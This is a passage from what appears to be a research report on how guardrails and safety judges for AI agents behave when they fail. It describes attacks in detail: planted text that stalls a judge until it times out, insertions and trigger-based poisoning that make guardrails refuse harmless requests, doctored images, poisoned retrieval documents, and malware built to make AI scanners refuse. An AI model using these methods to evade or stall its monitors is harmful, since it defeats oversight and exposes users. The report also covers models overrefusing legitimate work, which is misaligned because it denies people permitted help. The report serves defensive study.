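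These numbers probably understate the risk for guardrails. The screening excluded gaps that appear only after a user changes a default setting, and Gemini CLI's policy check is off by default. The analysis also covered harmful replies but not missing ones. An attacker who can make a judge time out doesn't need a harmful reply, because a check written like Gemini CLI's approves the action when no reply arrives.

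The 114 gaps amounted to 60 distinct faults, and Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of them. One was in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser. Its policy engine correctly denied a click in every run, but the code that performs the clicks never reads the engine's decision, so the denial had no effect.

Nearly all of these tests replaced the agents' usual models with a single one, deepseek-v4-flash. They tried at most ten phrasings per fault, so they show that the faults can occur but not how often. For 15 of the 22 faults that never triggered, the model or the service hosting it declined to produce the harmful value. Switching to a more compliant model could remove that protection even if the agent's code stayed the same.

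Weng and colleagues wrote a patch for each of the 38 faults, and every patch stopped the original attack. For 23 of the faults, no variant of the attack or side route still worked after the patch. They sent the patches privately to the agents' maintainers. They don't say whether they reported the Gemini CLI policy check as a fault, and they may not have, since it is optional.

Google does not appear to have announced a fix for it by mid-October. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints the project's lists of changes up to version 0.64.0, released on October 14. None of the entries mentions the policy check, although a vaguely titled one could include a fix. Google has made similar checks in the program fail closed. Version 0.59.0 did this for the check on whether to trust a project folder. An earlier fix, listed in changelogs-info's *gemini cli*, did it for YOLO mode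 when the program can't parse a shell command covered by restricted rules.

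## PolicyGuard and AuthGuard-R: two designs that block on error

Many of the agents in the code study kept going when a check failed. Two research designs from 2026 block on any error instead. PolicyGuard, from August, checks what programmers are about to send to a coding agent, and AuthGuard-R, from September, checks what a robot is about to do.

### PolicyGuard: only a clear "allow" releases the prompt

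Programmers paste error messages, settings files and code into coding agents, and that text sometimes contains passwords or customer data. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a guardrail that reads each prompt before it reaches the agent's model. The judge is gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a version of the OpenAI judge described earlier. It compares the prompt with a 106-line policy in plain language and answers "allow", "block" or "review". The researchers count "review" as a block.

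PolicyGuard also blocks the prompt whenever it gets no usable answer from the judge. This happens if the judge takes longer than ten seconds (a limit the operator can change) or if the network or the judge's server returns an error. It also happens if the reply isn't valid JSON, the structured format the program expects, or if the program doesn't recognize the decision in it.

Park and colleagues justify these rules on the grounds that a missed secret causes "irreversible data exposure", while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer."

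PolicyGuard was tested on 927 invented prompts held out while the policy was written. It blocked 355 of the 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). The median check took 0.67 seconds, and 95% finished within 2.4 seconds, so the ten-second limit should rarely matter on a healthy server. The 96.5% measures more than leak detection, because more than a quarter of the sensitive prompts in the full collection were attempts to manipulate the judge.

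The test also didn't apply the rule about unreadable replies. The judge returned invalid JSON for 93 of the 927 prompts, and the researchers used a more lenient parser to recover its verdicts. The table shows estimated results with the rule applied, assuming the unreadable replies were spread evenly over the test.

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Sensitive prompts missed (of 368) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 559) |
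|---|---|---|
| Recover the verdict (measured) | 13 | 17 |
| Block the prompt (estimated) | 12 | 71 |
| Allow the prompt (estimated) | 49 | 15 |

Following the written rule would have blocked about 54 more harmless prompts to catch one more sensitive one. Failing open would have nearly quadrupled the misses. The default matters more here than in the first section's calculation because this judge gives an unreadable reply to one prompt in ten, while that guardrail failed on one request in a thousand. Recovering the verdict is the best of the three options. A fourth option is to use a judge that follows the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B returned valid JSON every time, though they caught only 86% and 90% of the sensitive prompts.

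### How bad a leak has to be

The irreversibility argument compares one leak with one wrong block, but blocking every prompt during an outage stops far more harmless prompts than leaks, because few prompts contain secrets. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that users had pasted real keys into 84 of 82,843 ChatGPT coding conversations from 2023 and 2024, or 0.1%. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) found pasted credentials in 0.46% of 230,935 sessions with a security-testing agent, whose users probably handle credentials more than most programmers do. Both counts leave out customer data and business secrets, so they understate how often PolicyGuard would have something to catch. They also cover whole conversations, so they overstate the chance that any single prompt contains a credential.

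If 0.1% of unchecked prompts are sensitive, the expected-cost rule favors blocking them all when a leak is more than about 985 times as bad as a wrong block. At 0.46%, the threshold is about 217 times. If a wrong block wastes five minutes of a developer's time, a leak has to be worse than losing 82 hours of work at the lower rate, or 18 hours at the higher one. Replacing a leaked key to a test server takes much less time than that, while exposing a hospital's patient records would do far more harm.

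Some leaks are also less permanent than the argument implies. In June 2024, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in and advised affected users to replace their credentials, which makes the stolen ones useless. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which describes the incident, also cites research showing that many keys exposed in public code stayed valid long afterward. Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't publish the keys they found because some were still in use.

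A company can therefore replace a leaked key only if somebody notices the leak. If its guardrail fails open, it could save the unchecked prompts, scan them once the judge is working again, and replace any key that got out. It can't make leaked patient records or news of an unannounced merger secret again, so the argument that leaks are irreversible is much stronger for those.

People also find ways around a guardrail that blocks too often. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) cites a warning from the security researchers Chess and McGraw that a high rate of false positives may lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. At the measured rate, a developer who sends PolicyGuard 50 harmless prompts a day would have one or two wrongly blocked, or six or seven if the guardrail also blocked every unreadable reply. Seven of the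 17 prompts wrongly blocked in the test were questions about procedures, such as how to replace a key, so the guardrail can hinder someone trying to fix a leak.

According to GitHub's *About push protection*, the code-hosting service blocks code that appears to contain a secret but lets the programmer override the block by giving a reason. If the reason is "I'll fix it later", GitHub opens an alert. A company can also require designated reviewers to approve overrides. PolicyGuard could adopt a similar compromise during an outage by asking the developer to confirm that a prompt contains nothing confidential. That would catch fewer secrets than a block, since people who paste a key by accident don't know it is there, but it would delay the developer by seconds instead of minutes.

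### AuthGuard-R: refusing a command to a moving machine

A developer whose prompt is blocked only loses some time, but stopping a robot when its guardrail fails can be dangerous because the robot may be moving or holding something. An arm that freezes while pressing on someone's hand keeps pressing, and a delivery robot that stops in a fire exit blocks the way out.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) deals with robots that use a language model to plan their actions. It focuses mainly on harmless-looking changes to a robot's task. In the paper's example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. The new route is physically safe, so a guardrail that checks only for collisions and excessive speed would allow it, even though no authorized person approved the change.

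AuthGuard-R compares each proposed action with a mission digitally signed by the operator. The mission lists the permitted actions, objects and places, along with constraints such as speed and time limits. The checker uses fixed rules instead of a judge, and a separate safety gate checks for physical danger. An action must pass both checks before the robot carries it out.

The checker blocks an ordinary action on any error, such as an invalid signature, an expired mission, a missing detail, out-of-date information about the robot's surroundings, or a crash in the checker's own rules. It returns a reason and may ask the operator for clarification or a newly signed mission.

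Emergency actions have a separate policy, approved in advance. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that it could allow the robot to stop, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. Each action would be available only under narrow conditions, because an attacker could exploit an exemption that is too broad. In one of their early tests, the permission to return to base was too broad because it didn't require the robot's battery to be low, and the checker accepted a return that it should have refused. After the researchers added the condition, the checker rejected the same action.

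The conditions can also depend on which parts have failed. If the checker refused an action because the robot's position data was out of date, using the same data to return to a marked position could be dangerous. Releasing a grip helps if the robot is holding a person's arm, but could injure someone if the robot is holding a heavy box above them.

Even stopping a robot takes planning, because a fast or heavily loaded one can tip over or slide. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence for robots that have no acceptable action left. The robot first tries a braking maneuver that engineers have verified in advance for every situation it is meant to operate in. If that doesn't work, it backs up to its last position with an acceptable action, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control. The paper recommends reporting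 how often a robot uses each step alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops isn't useful, even if it is safe.

Emergency stops have to be easy to trigger, which makes them easy to abuse. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) shows that false safety warnings can make LLM-controlled robots halt. A robot that ignored all spoken warnings would avoid this problem, but it would also ignore a bystander in real danger.

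### What the robot tests covered

Chepuri and Srivastava planted instructions to try to make two planning models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, depart from signed missions. In 240 attempts, Claude proposed 23 unauthorized actions and Qwen proposed 86. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. It also rejected 11 attacks that the researchers built by hand, all of which passed the safety gate, and allowed seven harmless actions.

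The perfect score is not very surprising, because each unauthorized action contradicted something in the signed mission and the checker compares the two. The result shows that the code works on these cases and that its decisions don't depend on how easily the planner is fooled. Seven harmless actions are too few to show how often the checker would refuse legitimate work. A checker that wrongly refused one action in four would still have about a 13% chance of allowing all seven.

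The researchers didn't test AuthGuard-R's emergency actions or what happens when its checker crashes, and they reported no delays. They ran the tests on descriptions of actions, without a simulator or a physical robot, so the case for its failure policy depends on the researchers' reasoning. The same is largely true of PolicyGuard, which Park and colleagues didn't test during an outage or a timeout.

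### Paths around a crashed checker

A system can fail open even if its checker's rules fail closed. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a robot's controller, the software that drives its motors, shouldn't execute the model's raw command just because the checker has crashed. This can happen if the planner sends commands straight to the controller and the checker can only veto them, because a crashed checker can't veto anything.

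Their solution is to make the checker the only route to the motors, so a crash cuts off commands. The controller then needs its own rule for what to do when commands stop arriving. If it keeps following the last speed it received, the robot will keep driving after the checker crashes.

Coding agents have the same weakness. PolicyGuard runs as a hook, a script that the agent starts at a set point in its work, and the agent's error handling determines what happens if the script breaks. In March 2026, a hook in OpenAI's agent Codex could reject a prompt by exiting with code 2, but Codex treated every other error code as non-blocking (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive*). A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1. If PolicyGuard crashed that way before it could report a block, Codex would send the prompt, even though all of PolicyGuard's rules would block it.

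OpenAI's *Hooks* recommends hooks for catching accidentally pasted keys, but it also describes a similar gap for hooks that check tool calls. As of May 2026, such a hook could return "ask" to have a person decide, but Codex didn't yet support this. Codex marked the hook as failed, reported the error and ran the tool call anyway.

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a setting called `onFailure` lets the user choose "continue" or "block" when a hook fails. The default for hooks that call a web service is "continue", so a company that installs a fail-closed guardrail there has to change this setting too. It also has to keep the guardrail's own time limit shorter than the agent's limit for the hook. Otherwise the agent cancels the script before it can block anything, and the agent's default applies.

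The simplest test is to kill the checker mid-request and see whether the action still happens. Disconnecting only the judge would miss all of these gaps, because the checker would still be running and could report a block.

### A safe state for each action

PolicyGuard can treat all its errors alike because blocking a prompt changes nothing else. For a robot, "closed" has to mean the state that does the least harm, and reaching that state may take an action. The same is true of software agents that change things outside a conversation. The table gives examples of what a designer might choose and what must still work for each choice to be safe.

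| Situation when the check fails | Least harmful response | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt may contain patient records | Hold the prompt and retry the check | Nothing else |
| Prompt may contain a replaceable key | Ask the developer, then scan the prompt later | A saved copy of the prompt |
| Parked robot is about to move | Refuse the command | The brakes |
| Robot is driving | Brake in a way that engineers have verified | The brakes and the motor controller |
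| Robot arm is pressing on a person | Release the force | Sensors that show what the arm is touching |
| Agent is halfway through a database change | Undo the change | The database connection and a record of the change |

In the last case, a guardrail that refuses every command would also block the one that undoes the change. The agent's developer could approve that command in advance, as AuthGuard-R does for emergency actions, but would have to limit the approval to the unfinished change. Otherwise, an attacker who could crash the guardrail might use the approval to erase finished work.

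## An attack that slows the guardrail until it times out

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, slowed the judge that checks an agent's actions by planting text in web pages, files and messages that the agent reads as it works. The text made the judge's analysis of the next action so long that the verdict came minutes late or never. The application then has to fall back on its default while handling content that the attacker wrote. This undermines the case for failing open, which assumed that guardrails break by accident, on requests no more dangerous than the rest.

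### Why a judge can get stuck

A judge that checks an agent usually sees the user's request, the proposed action and whatever the agent has been reading, because a planted instruction could be anywhere in that material. Developers tell the judge to consider each kind of risk and weigh the evidence before giving a verdict. The judge writes this analysis one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer analysis takes longer. The length isn't fixed in advance and depends on how much the judge finds to analyze, which an attacker can influence through a page the agent reads.

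Earlier attacks of this kind mostly gave a model an unrelated hard problem, such as a puzzle. That works poorly on a judge, which tends to inspect the puzzle instead of solving it. Zhou and colleagues wrote text that looked relevant to the safety analysis, so the judge kept doing its assigned task. Once the analysis grew long, the judge's earlier output kept it going, and the judge was filling in a template more than reasoning. Its attention to the headings in its own output rose to 9.6 times the usual level, and its next token became much easier to predict.

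The attacker doesn't need access to the judge, its instructions or the agent, but can't force the agent to visit a page. Zhou and colleagues tuned their text on an open model, TS-Guard-8B, then tested it on that model and seven others. The eight judges wrote 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as they did for harmless text of the same length, which shows that the attack carries over to other models. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model used to compare attack methods, the new attack lengthened the reasoning 27.7 times, while six earlier methods lengthened it at most 1.2 times.

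These multiples depend partly on the output limits the experimenters set. Many of the judges repeated themselves until they reached the limit. As the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out, the multiple in such cases mostly reflects how far the limit is above the normal length. A judge limited to twice its usual output can't write 63 times as much, but the limit may cut it off before it gives a verdict.

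### A shopping agent under four conditions

Zhou and colleagues built a small online store and gave an agent ten shopping tasks, such as searching for a product or checking out. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a guardrail called WebGuard checked each action against the contents of the page. The team ran the tasks on a clean site, then on a poisoned one with three different timeout settings.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Guardrail time per step | Guardrail tokens per task | Timeouts |
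|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, 30-second timeout, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second timeout, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 5,644 | 34 |

When the application allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed a checkout in 11 steps, 10 of them unreviewed, and submitted a payment. When the application instead blocked actions after a timeout, the guardrail stopped 34 of 55 actions.

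The agent completed one more task under "allow" than on the clean site. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the timeouts let through legitimate actions that the guardrail would have wrongly blocked. That may be right, but a difference of one task in ten could easily be chance. Even the gap between 6 and 3 completed tasks is weak evidence, since two settings with the same true success rate would differ by three or more tasks about one time in four. The 34 blocked actions are much better evidence that the closed default disrupted the agent.

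The agent made the payment because the user had asked it to check out. The test shows that a payment can go through without review, but not that an attacker can steal money this way.

The timeout did limit the resources the attack consumed. With no timeout, the guardrail spent nearly 22 minutes on the checkout task, compared with about 10 seconds on the clean site, and that one task used more than half of all the tokens in its condition. With the timeout set to "allow", the average task used 92% fewer guardrail tokens. The paper doesn't explain why the condition without a timeout had five timeouts, or why steps under "block" averaged 57.5 seconds when the limit was 30 seconds. The agent or the guardrail may have retried.

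### How a timeout changes the odds

Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, meaning that it contains text written to stall the guardrail, and that 90% of hostile requests time out but only 0.1% of harmless ones do. In a million requests, 90 of the 100 hostile ones time out, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 8% of the timed-out requests (90 of 1,090) are therefore hostile, roughly 800 times the share among all requests.

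In general, if p is the share of requests that are hostile, a is the chance that a hostile request times out and b is the chance that a harmless one does, then

P(hostile, given a timeout) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The result depends heavily on the ratio of a to b, which is 900 in this example. If a server crashes, every request times out, so the ratio is 1 and a timeout provides no information about the request.

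By the expected-cost rule, blocking an average unchecked request in this traffic is worthwhile only if one allowed harm is worse than 9,999 wrong blocks. If every hostile request would do harm, that threshold falls to about 11 for a request that has timed out. A developer who chose to fail open because a harm was only 500 times as bad as a wrong block would have made the right choice for average traffic, but a badly wrong one for requests that timed out during an attack.

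The 90% figure is invented, but the shopping test gives some support for a high one. In that test, 34 of 55 actions (62%) timed out. If hostile requests timed out at that rate, they would still make up nearly 6% of all timeouts. The table shows that the timeout rate for harmless requests affects this share more.

| State of the guardrail | Harmless requests that time out | Hostile share of timeouts | Blocking pays if a harm is worse than |
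|---|---|---|---|
| Running normally | 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 wrong blocks |
| Busy | 1% | 0.9% | 111 wrong blocks |
| Badly congested | 10% | 0.09% | 1,111 wrong blocks |
| Down | 100% | 0.01% | 9,999 wrong blocks |

The first three rows assume that 90% of hostile requests time out, and the last assumes that all of them do.

An application can estimate which row it is in by counting recent timeouts. If one request times out while hundreds of others finish normally, that request is suspicious. If everything times out, the server is probably down. A chatbot could therefore block a request that times out alone but fail open during a general outage. An attacker could try to get around this rule by causing enough congestion to look like an outage, so the rule is a poor choice for any application that could do serious harm.

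Retrying the check also helps distinguish attacks from harmless timeouts. If harmless timeouts were independent, only about one harmless request in a million would time out twice, compared with 81% of hostile ones, and about 99% of double timeouts would be hostile. The real share would be lower because a very long but innocent document may time out every time, but a second timeout is still much stronger evidence of an attack than the first. Each retry also lets the attacker tie up the guardrail for another 30 seconds.

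Letting a hostile request through doesn't always cause harm. The poisoned store stalled the guardrail, but the agent's next action was still an ordinary purchase. If only one hostile page in ten also leads the agent to do something harmful, the chance of harm after a timeout is about 0.8%. Blocking is then the better choice when one harm is worse than about 120 wrong blocks, a threshold still far below 9,999.

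### Whether the attacker wins either way

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever default the defender chooses. This is true in the sense that neither default gives the user an agent that is both checked and working, but what the attacker gains differs greatly between the two.

Planting text that slows the guardrail makes more sense on someone else's page than on one's own. A competitor could post it in a review on a rival store, or a stranger could contribute it in a file to a public code project. A store that planted it on its own pages would lose sales if visitors' agents failed closed, and it could turn those agents away more simply.

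A poisoned file can keep slowing a coding agent's checks for as long as it stays in the project, including for other developers. Zhou and colleagues tested this on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent in which the same model proposes each action and rates its risk. In the worst placement they tried, the file made the model's reasoning about 26 times as long on average. They estimate that this would raise the time spent on checks in a typical task from about 138 seconds to 59 minutes. They describe a test on 20 tasks, but their results table includes only three for each placement, so the average is uncertain. There is also less of a choice between failing open and failing closed in OpenHands, because the risk rating arrives in the same reply as the action, and if that reply never finishes, the agent has nothing to run.

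An attacker who only wants to stop an agent could also try to make its guardrail block harmless requests, as *Safeguard is a Double-edged Sword* (2024) describes.

If the application fails open, the attacker can gain more but also has more to do. Stalling the guardrail removes a check, but the attacker must still mislead the agent into misbehaving. Zhou and colleagues say that in one of their tests a guardrail used up its token budget and passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. They don't say how often this happened, and elsewhere they call such a bypass only a plausible consequence of failing open.

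When an agent has its own guardrail, failing closed limits the loss to the current task and the computing bill, while failing open can lose anything the agent has access to. The choice is harder when many agents share one guardrail.

### One stalled check, many waiting agents

Companies often run one guardrail for several agents because each one needs expensive hardware. Zhou and colleagues tested this arrangement with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and LangGraph, a framework for building systems of cooperating agents. One agent gave tasks to four worker agents, which shared a guardrail that handled one call at a time.

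The longest reported call took about 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal, but the average slowdown was 8 to 10 times for the two most effective places to plant the text. With one poisoned worker, the system's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds for checks on their own harmless work.

Both defaults do more harm when applications share a guardrail. If the applications fail closed, one poisoned document can stop agents that never read it. If they fail open, those agents continue without checks, and a second attacker could exploit the gap without stalling anything. A timeout is also weaker evidence that a request is malicious, because most of the requests caught in the queue are harmless.

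How far the delay spreads depends on how the server schedules its work. Modern servers generate many replies at once and start a new one whenever another finishes, so a long reply takes up one slot without blocking the rest. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a server like this in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. When 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their replies. They conclude that such attacks mostly slow the attacker's own requests.

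That protection fails when the server runs out of memory for the replies in progress. When Wang and colleagues aimed an attack at filling the server's memory, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds with one model and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with another. Even under an ordinary long-reply attack, the slowest 1% of requests in one of their tests waited more than 58 seconds, up from 0.27, although the average wait stayed under two seconds. A guardrail with a 30-second timeout would lose some verdicts in that test.

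### Caps and faster judges

A timeout limits how long the application waits, while a token cap limits how much the judge writes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* distinguishes caps that the server enforces from instructions to be brief, and only an enforced cap guarantees a maximum. Zhou and colleagues tested a timeout in the shopping experiment and found that it limited the cost but left the agent either unchecked or blocked.

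The cap is also hard to set. *OTora* (2026), which studies similar attacks on agents, warns that tight budgets cut off legitimate long reasoning, while loose ones leave room for slow, persistent attacks. A limit on each check doesn't limit the whole task. At 30 seconds per check, an agent that takes 30 actions could spend 15 minutes waiting for verdicts without ever exceeding the limit. The application also needs a budget for the whole task and a rule for what happens when that budget runs out.

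A judge that normally answers quickly can have a much shorter time limit. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various guard models, so even the slowest normally finishes hundreds of times faster than the 12-minute call. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a judge that reasons inside the network instead of writing its reasoning out. Its largest version makes a routine decision in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a similar judge that writes its reasoning out, and classifies requests slightly more accurately. These speeds come from ordinary safety checks, so they don't show that the judge would withstand text written to stall it.

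Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that short answers help. ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that control a desktop computer, has learned to write a brief analysis and stop, and planted text alone lengthened that analysis only a little. They slowed ShieldAgent 14-fold only by also forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point. Forcing it to continue seems to require control over how the guardrail runs, which the attacker they describe does not have.

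An application could therefore fall back on a short-answer classifier when the slow judge times out. The classifier would miss some harmful actions that the judge would have caught, but it would stop some that a default "allow" would let through.

### Filters and stronger judges

Screening the text before it reached the judge didn't work. A common classifier for planted instructions scored Zhou and colleagues' planted text below 0.001, while well-known attacks scored 1.0. The text is fluent and contains no harmful instructions for the agent, so it has few of the features the classifier detects.

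The results don't clearly support the researchers' further claim that stronger judges produce longer loops because they follow the structure in the text more faithfully. On the poisoned shopping page, the check took 27.6 times as long with GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9 times as long with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Qwen3.5-9B slowed by only 2.8 times, even though the researchers had tuned the text on it. A model that already reasons at length uses more tokens to begin with, so the same number of extra tokens gives a smaller multiple. The commercial models in the main comparison were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all small or fast, so the study doesn't show how the most capable models would respond.

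Another approach is to detect the loop as it happens. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) describes a system that detects excessive or repetitive reasoning from a model's attention patterns and intervenes. It might work on judges, since Zhou and colleagues found unusual attention patterns in theirs. Stopping the loop wouldn't by itself produce a verdict, but detecting it would give the application a better reason to block than a timeout alone, because a crashed server can also cause a timeout but doesn't cause repetitive reasoning.

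### Separate capacity for each customer

A guardrail provider can stop one customer's stalled checks from delaying everyone else's. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an early method that counts the tokens each customer has received and serves whoever has received the fewest. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other methods on an ordinary language model server. Three customers asked for short replies, while a fourth asked for replies 120 times as long. The table gives the waits that 1% of the short requests exceeded and the server's total output.

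| Method | Wait for first token | Wait for last token | Total output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 217 s | 220 s | 1,402 |
| Serve the least-served customer | 92.5 s | 96.4 s | 1,145 |
| Fixed share of memory | 0.9 s | 10.8 s | 860 |
| FairInference (deadlines for each token) | 1.1 s | 3.9 s | 975 |

The wait for the last token matters most for a judge that gives its verdict at the end. A fixed share of memory would still leave more than 1% of checks without a verdict under PolicyGuard's ten-second limit. Bali and colleagues' system, FairInference, would avoid most of those timeouts, but it produces about 30% less output than a server with no separation, so a provider would need more hardware to handle the same traffic.

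Separation also has a weakness against this attack, because the hostile requests come from the victims' own agents. A poisoned page that thousands of people visit would spread the load across many customers, none of whom would use more than a fair share.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar problem in an image-recognition system. A small model on each device answers easy cases and sends uncertain ones to a larger, shared model. The attackers altered images to make the small models uncertain, which overloaded the shared model. A budget for each source contained the attack when it came from 25 attackers, but not when the same amount of traffic was split among 250 identities.

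Adding a cap on the combined traffic of all unverified users cut the 99th-percentile wait for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It also raised the share of legitimate requests from unverified users that were turned away from 2.8% to 52%. Those users still got the small model's answer, but estimated accuracy across all legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5% as a result. A guardrail provider could similarly reserve capacity for known customers and give others a quick classifier's verdict when the judge is at capacity. However, these results are for images and don't show how many harmful actions the classifier would miss.

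### Stricter defaults for actions that can't be undone

A shopping agent, like a robot, can have a different default for each action. If a check times out while the agent is searching for shoes, allowing the search risks little. If it times out when the agent is about to pay, the application can hold the payment and ask the user. In the checkout task that ran with 10 unreviewed steps, the user might have had to answer only one question. An attacker could still cause that interruption, but it would delay the purchase by seconds rather than prevent it.

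*POLAR* (2026) tests a gate that vetoes an agent's tool call when there is no acceptable way to undo it. The gate relies on a hand-written catalog of actions and ways to reverse them. In simulated airline work, it raised the average scores of four of the six agents tested. A catalog should be harder to stall than a judge that writes out its reasoning, but someone has to maintain it, and a mistake in it could let through an irreversible action.

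*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies a similar gate for agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. Intercepting actions such as deletions and rollbacks reduced these needless corrections by about 72%. Both studies tested bad decisions by agents, not stalled guardrails, so they support treating irreversible actions differently but don't show how well this works during an attack.

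The catalog also has to cover actions that look harmless. An agent that types a customer's address into a search box on a hostile site has already sent it to the attacker, and closing the page won't get it back. When the guardrail times out, the system should therefore block any action that sends private data to an outside site, even a search.

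## An attack that makes the guardrail block harmless requests

The attack by Zhou and colleagues keeps a guardrail from answering in time. An attacker can also do damage by getting a guardrail to call harmless requests unsafe, even if it answers promptly. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, which first appeared in October 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested several ways of doing this on the guardrails of that time.

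### A few words in a template

Many programs put the user's question into a template, a fixed text kept in a settings file on the user's computer, before sending it to the model's server. In the main version of the attack, someone adds a few words to that file, either through a security hole in the program or by tricking the user into downloading a doctored template. The attacker doesn't change the server or the guardrail. Every request now includes the added words, and the guardrail classes most of these requests as unsafe.

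Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guardrail models. They assumed that the attacker had a copy of the guardrail, which is realistic because anyone can download one. Inserting ordinary English words, averaging 30 characters in total, made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of harmless requests. When the researchers barred the insertions from using a list of toxic words, the insertions grew to about 49 characters and the guardrail still blocked 97.6%, so a simple word filter would not have caught the attack. Newer versions did worse, with the first Llama Guard blocking 76% of requests, the second 90% and the third 93%, averaged over seven variants of the attack.

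Attackers who could only send requests and read the replies got Llama Guard 3 to block 51% to 87% of requests. They got GPT-4o, a chat model that refuses requests itself, to block only 12% to 16%. The researchers credit GPT-4o's reasoning, but that explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model.

An attacker can also poison the training data. After training on ten examples of harmless questions followed by refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2%. With 20 examples that taught the models to refuse only when an innocent-looking trigger sentence was present, the refusal rates were 78% and 12.5%. These are also chat models, so the results are weaker evidence about separate guardrails.

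Someone who can edit files on a user's computer can usually do worse than cause refusals. The researchers respond that refusals are stealthier, because a blocked request looks like a policy decision while a crashed program gets investigated. That makes sense for sabotage meant to last, but this is a narrow use. Later versions of the attack are more worrying because they need no access to the user's computer.

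### Pictures and documents

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, put the trigger in pictures. The attacker slightly changes a harmless photo and posts it online, and the guardrail then blocks people who upload it to an image editor or a chatbot. The researchers tested four image guardrails with realistic requests that they hadn't used to prepare the pictures. The guardrails blocked 76% to 86% of these requests under the larger of two limits on how much a picture could change. Compressing or blurring the pictures weakened the attack only a little.

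The attacker can also choose which kind of violation the guardrail flags. Meta's image guardrail labeled about 80% of one set of altered photos as violent crime. On a service that suspends accounts for repeated violations, the attack could get a victim's account suspended as well as block their requests.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, attacked systems that search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model that writes the answer. They planted a single document that made the model decline to answer, claiming that it lacked information or that the answer would be unsafe. The model itself declined, without a separate guardrail. A business could use such a document to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, and readers would have no false statement to check.

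On six small open models, the planted document stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered. The attack worked best on Llama 2 7B, which one safety benchmark ranked as the most trustworthy of three models. However, most of the planted text was gibberish that a filter for unnatural language could detect, and documents tuned on small models blocked at most 13% of answers from larger ones.

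Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted text that looked like a harmful request, and a single text could block answers to several questions. Under this attack, GPT-4 refused 79% of the questions in one public collection and about 25% in two others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated the attacks on nine models and found that newer models mostly ignore both kinds of text. Their own attack uses fluent documents that contain no instructions and present the subject of an ordinary question as a legal or physical risk. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 refused or failed to answer across three collections of questions. The filter is a small classifier that screens new documents for planted instructions.

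| Attack | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | 19.5% to 25.2% | 4.6% to 6.5% |
| Suo and colleagues | 2.0% to 5.6% | 0% to 3.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 68.5% to 94.5% | 67.8% to 76.0% |

Li and colleagues also tested six defenses, ranging from screening new documents to double-checking the model's refusals. The lowest refusal rate any of them achieved on any collection was 44%.

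The researchers had GPT-5.2 write the documents and revise them until a stand-in model refused to answer. Documents tested on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, still stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83% of questions in one collection. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers teaching their models similar refusal rules. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides independent evidence that wording can trigger refusals. It examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyberdefense competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them.

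### Malware that makes the scanner refuse

Attackers already use planted text against security tools. Many development teams have a model read suspicious code packages before installing them. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that opens with text on a subject models are trained to refuse. The text does not affect how the malware runs.

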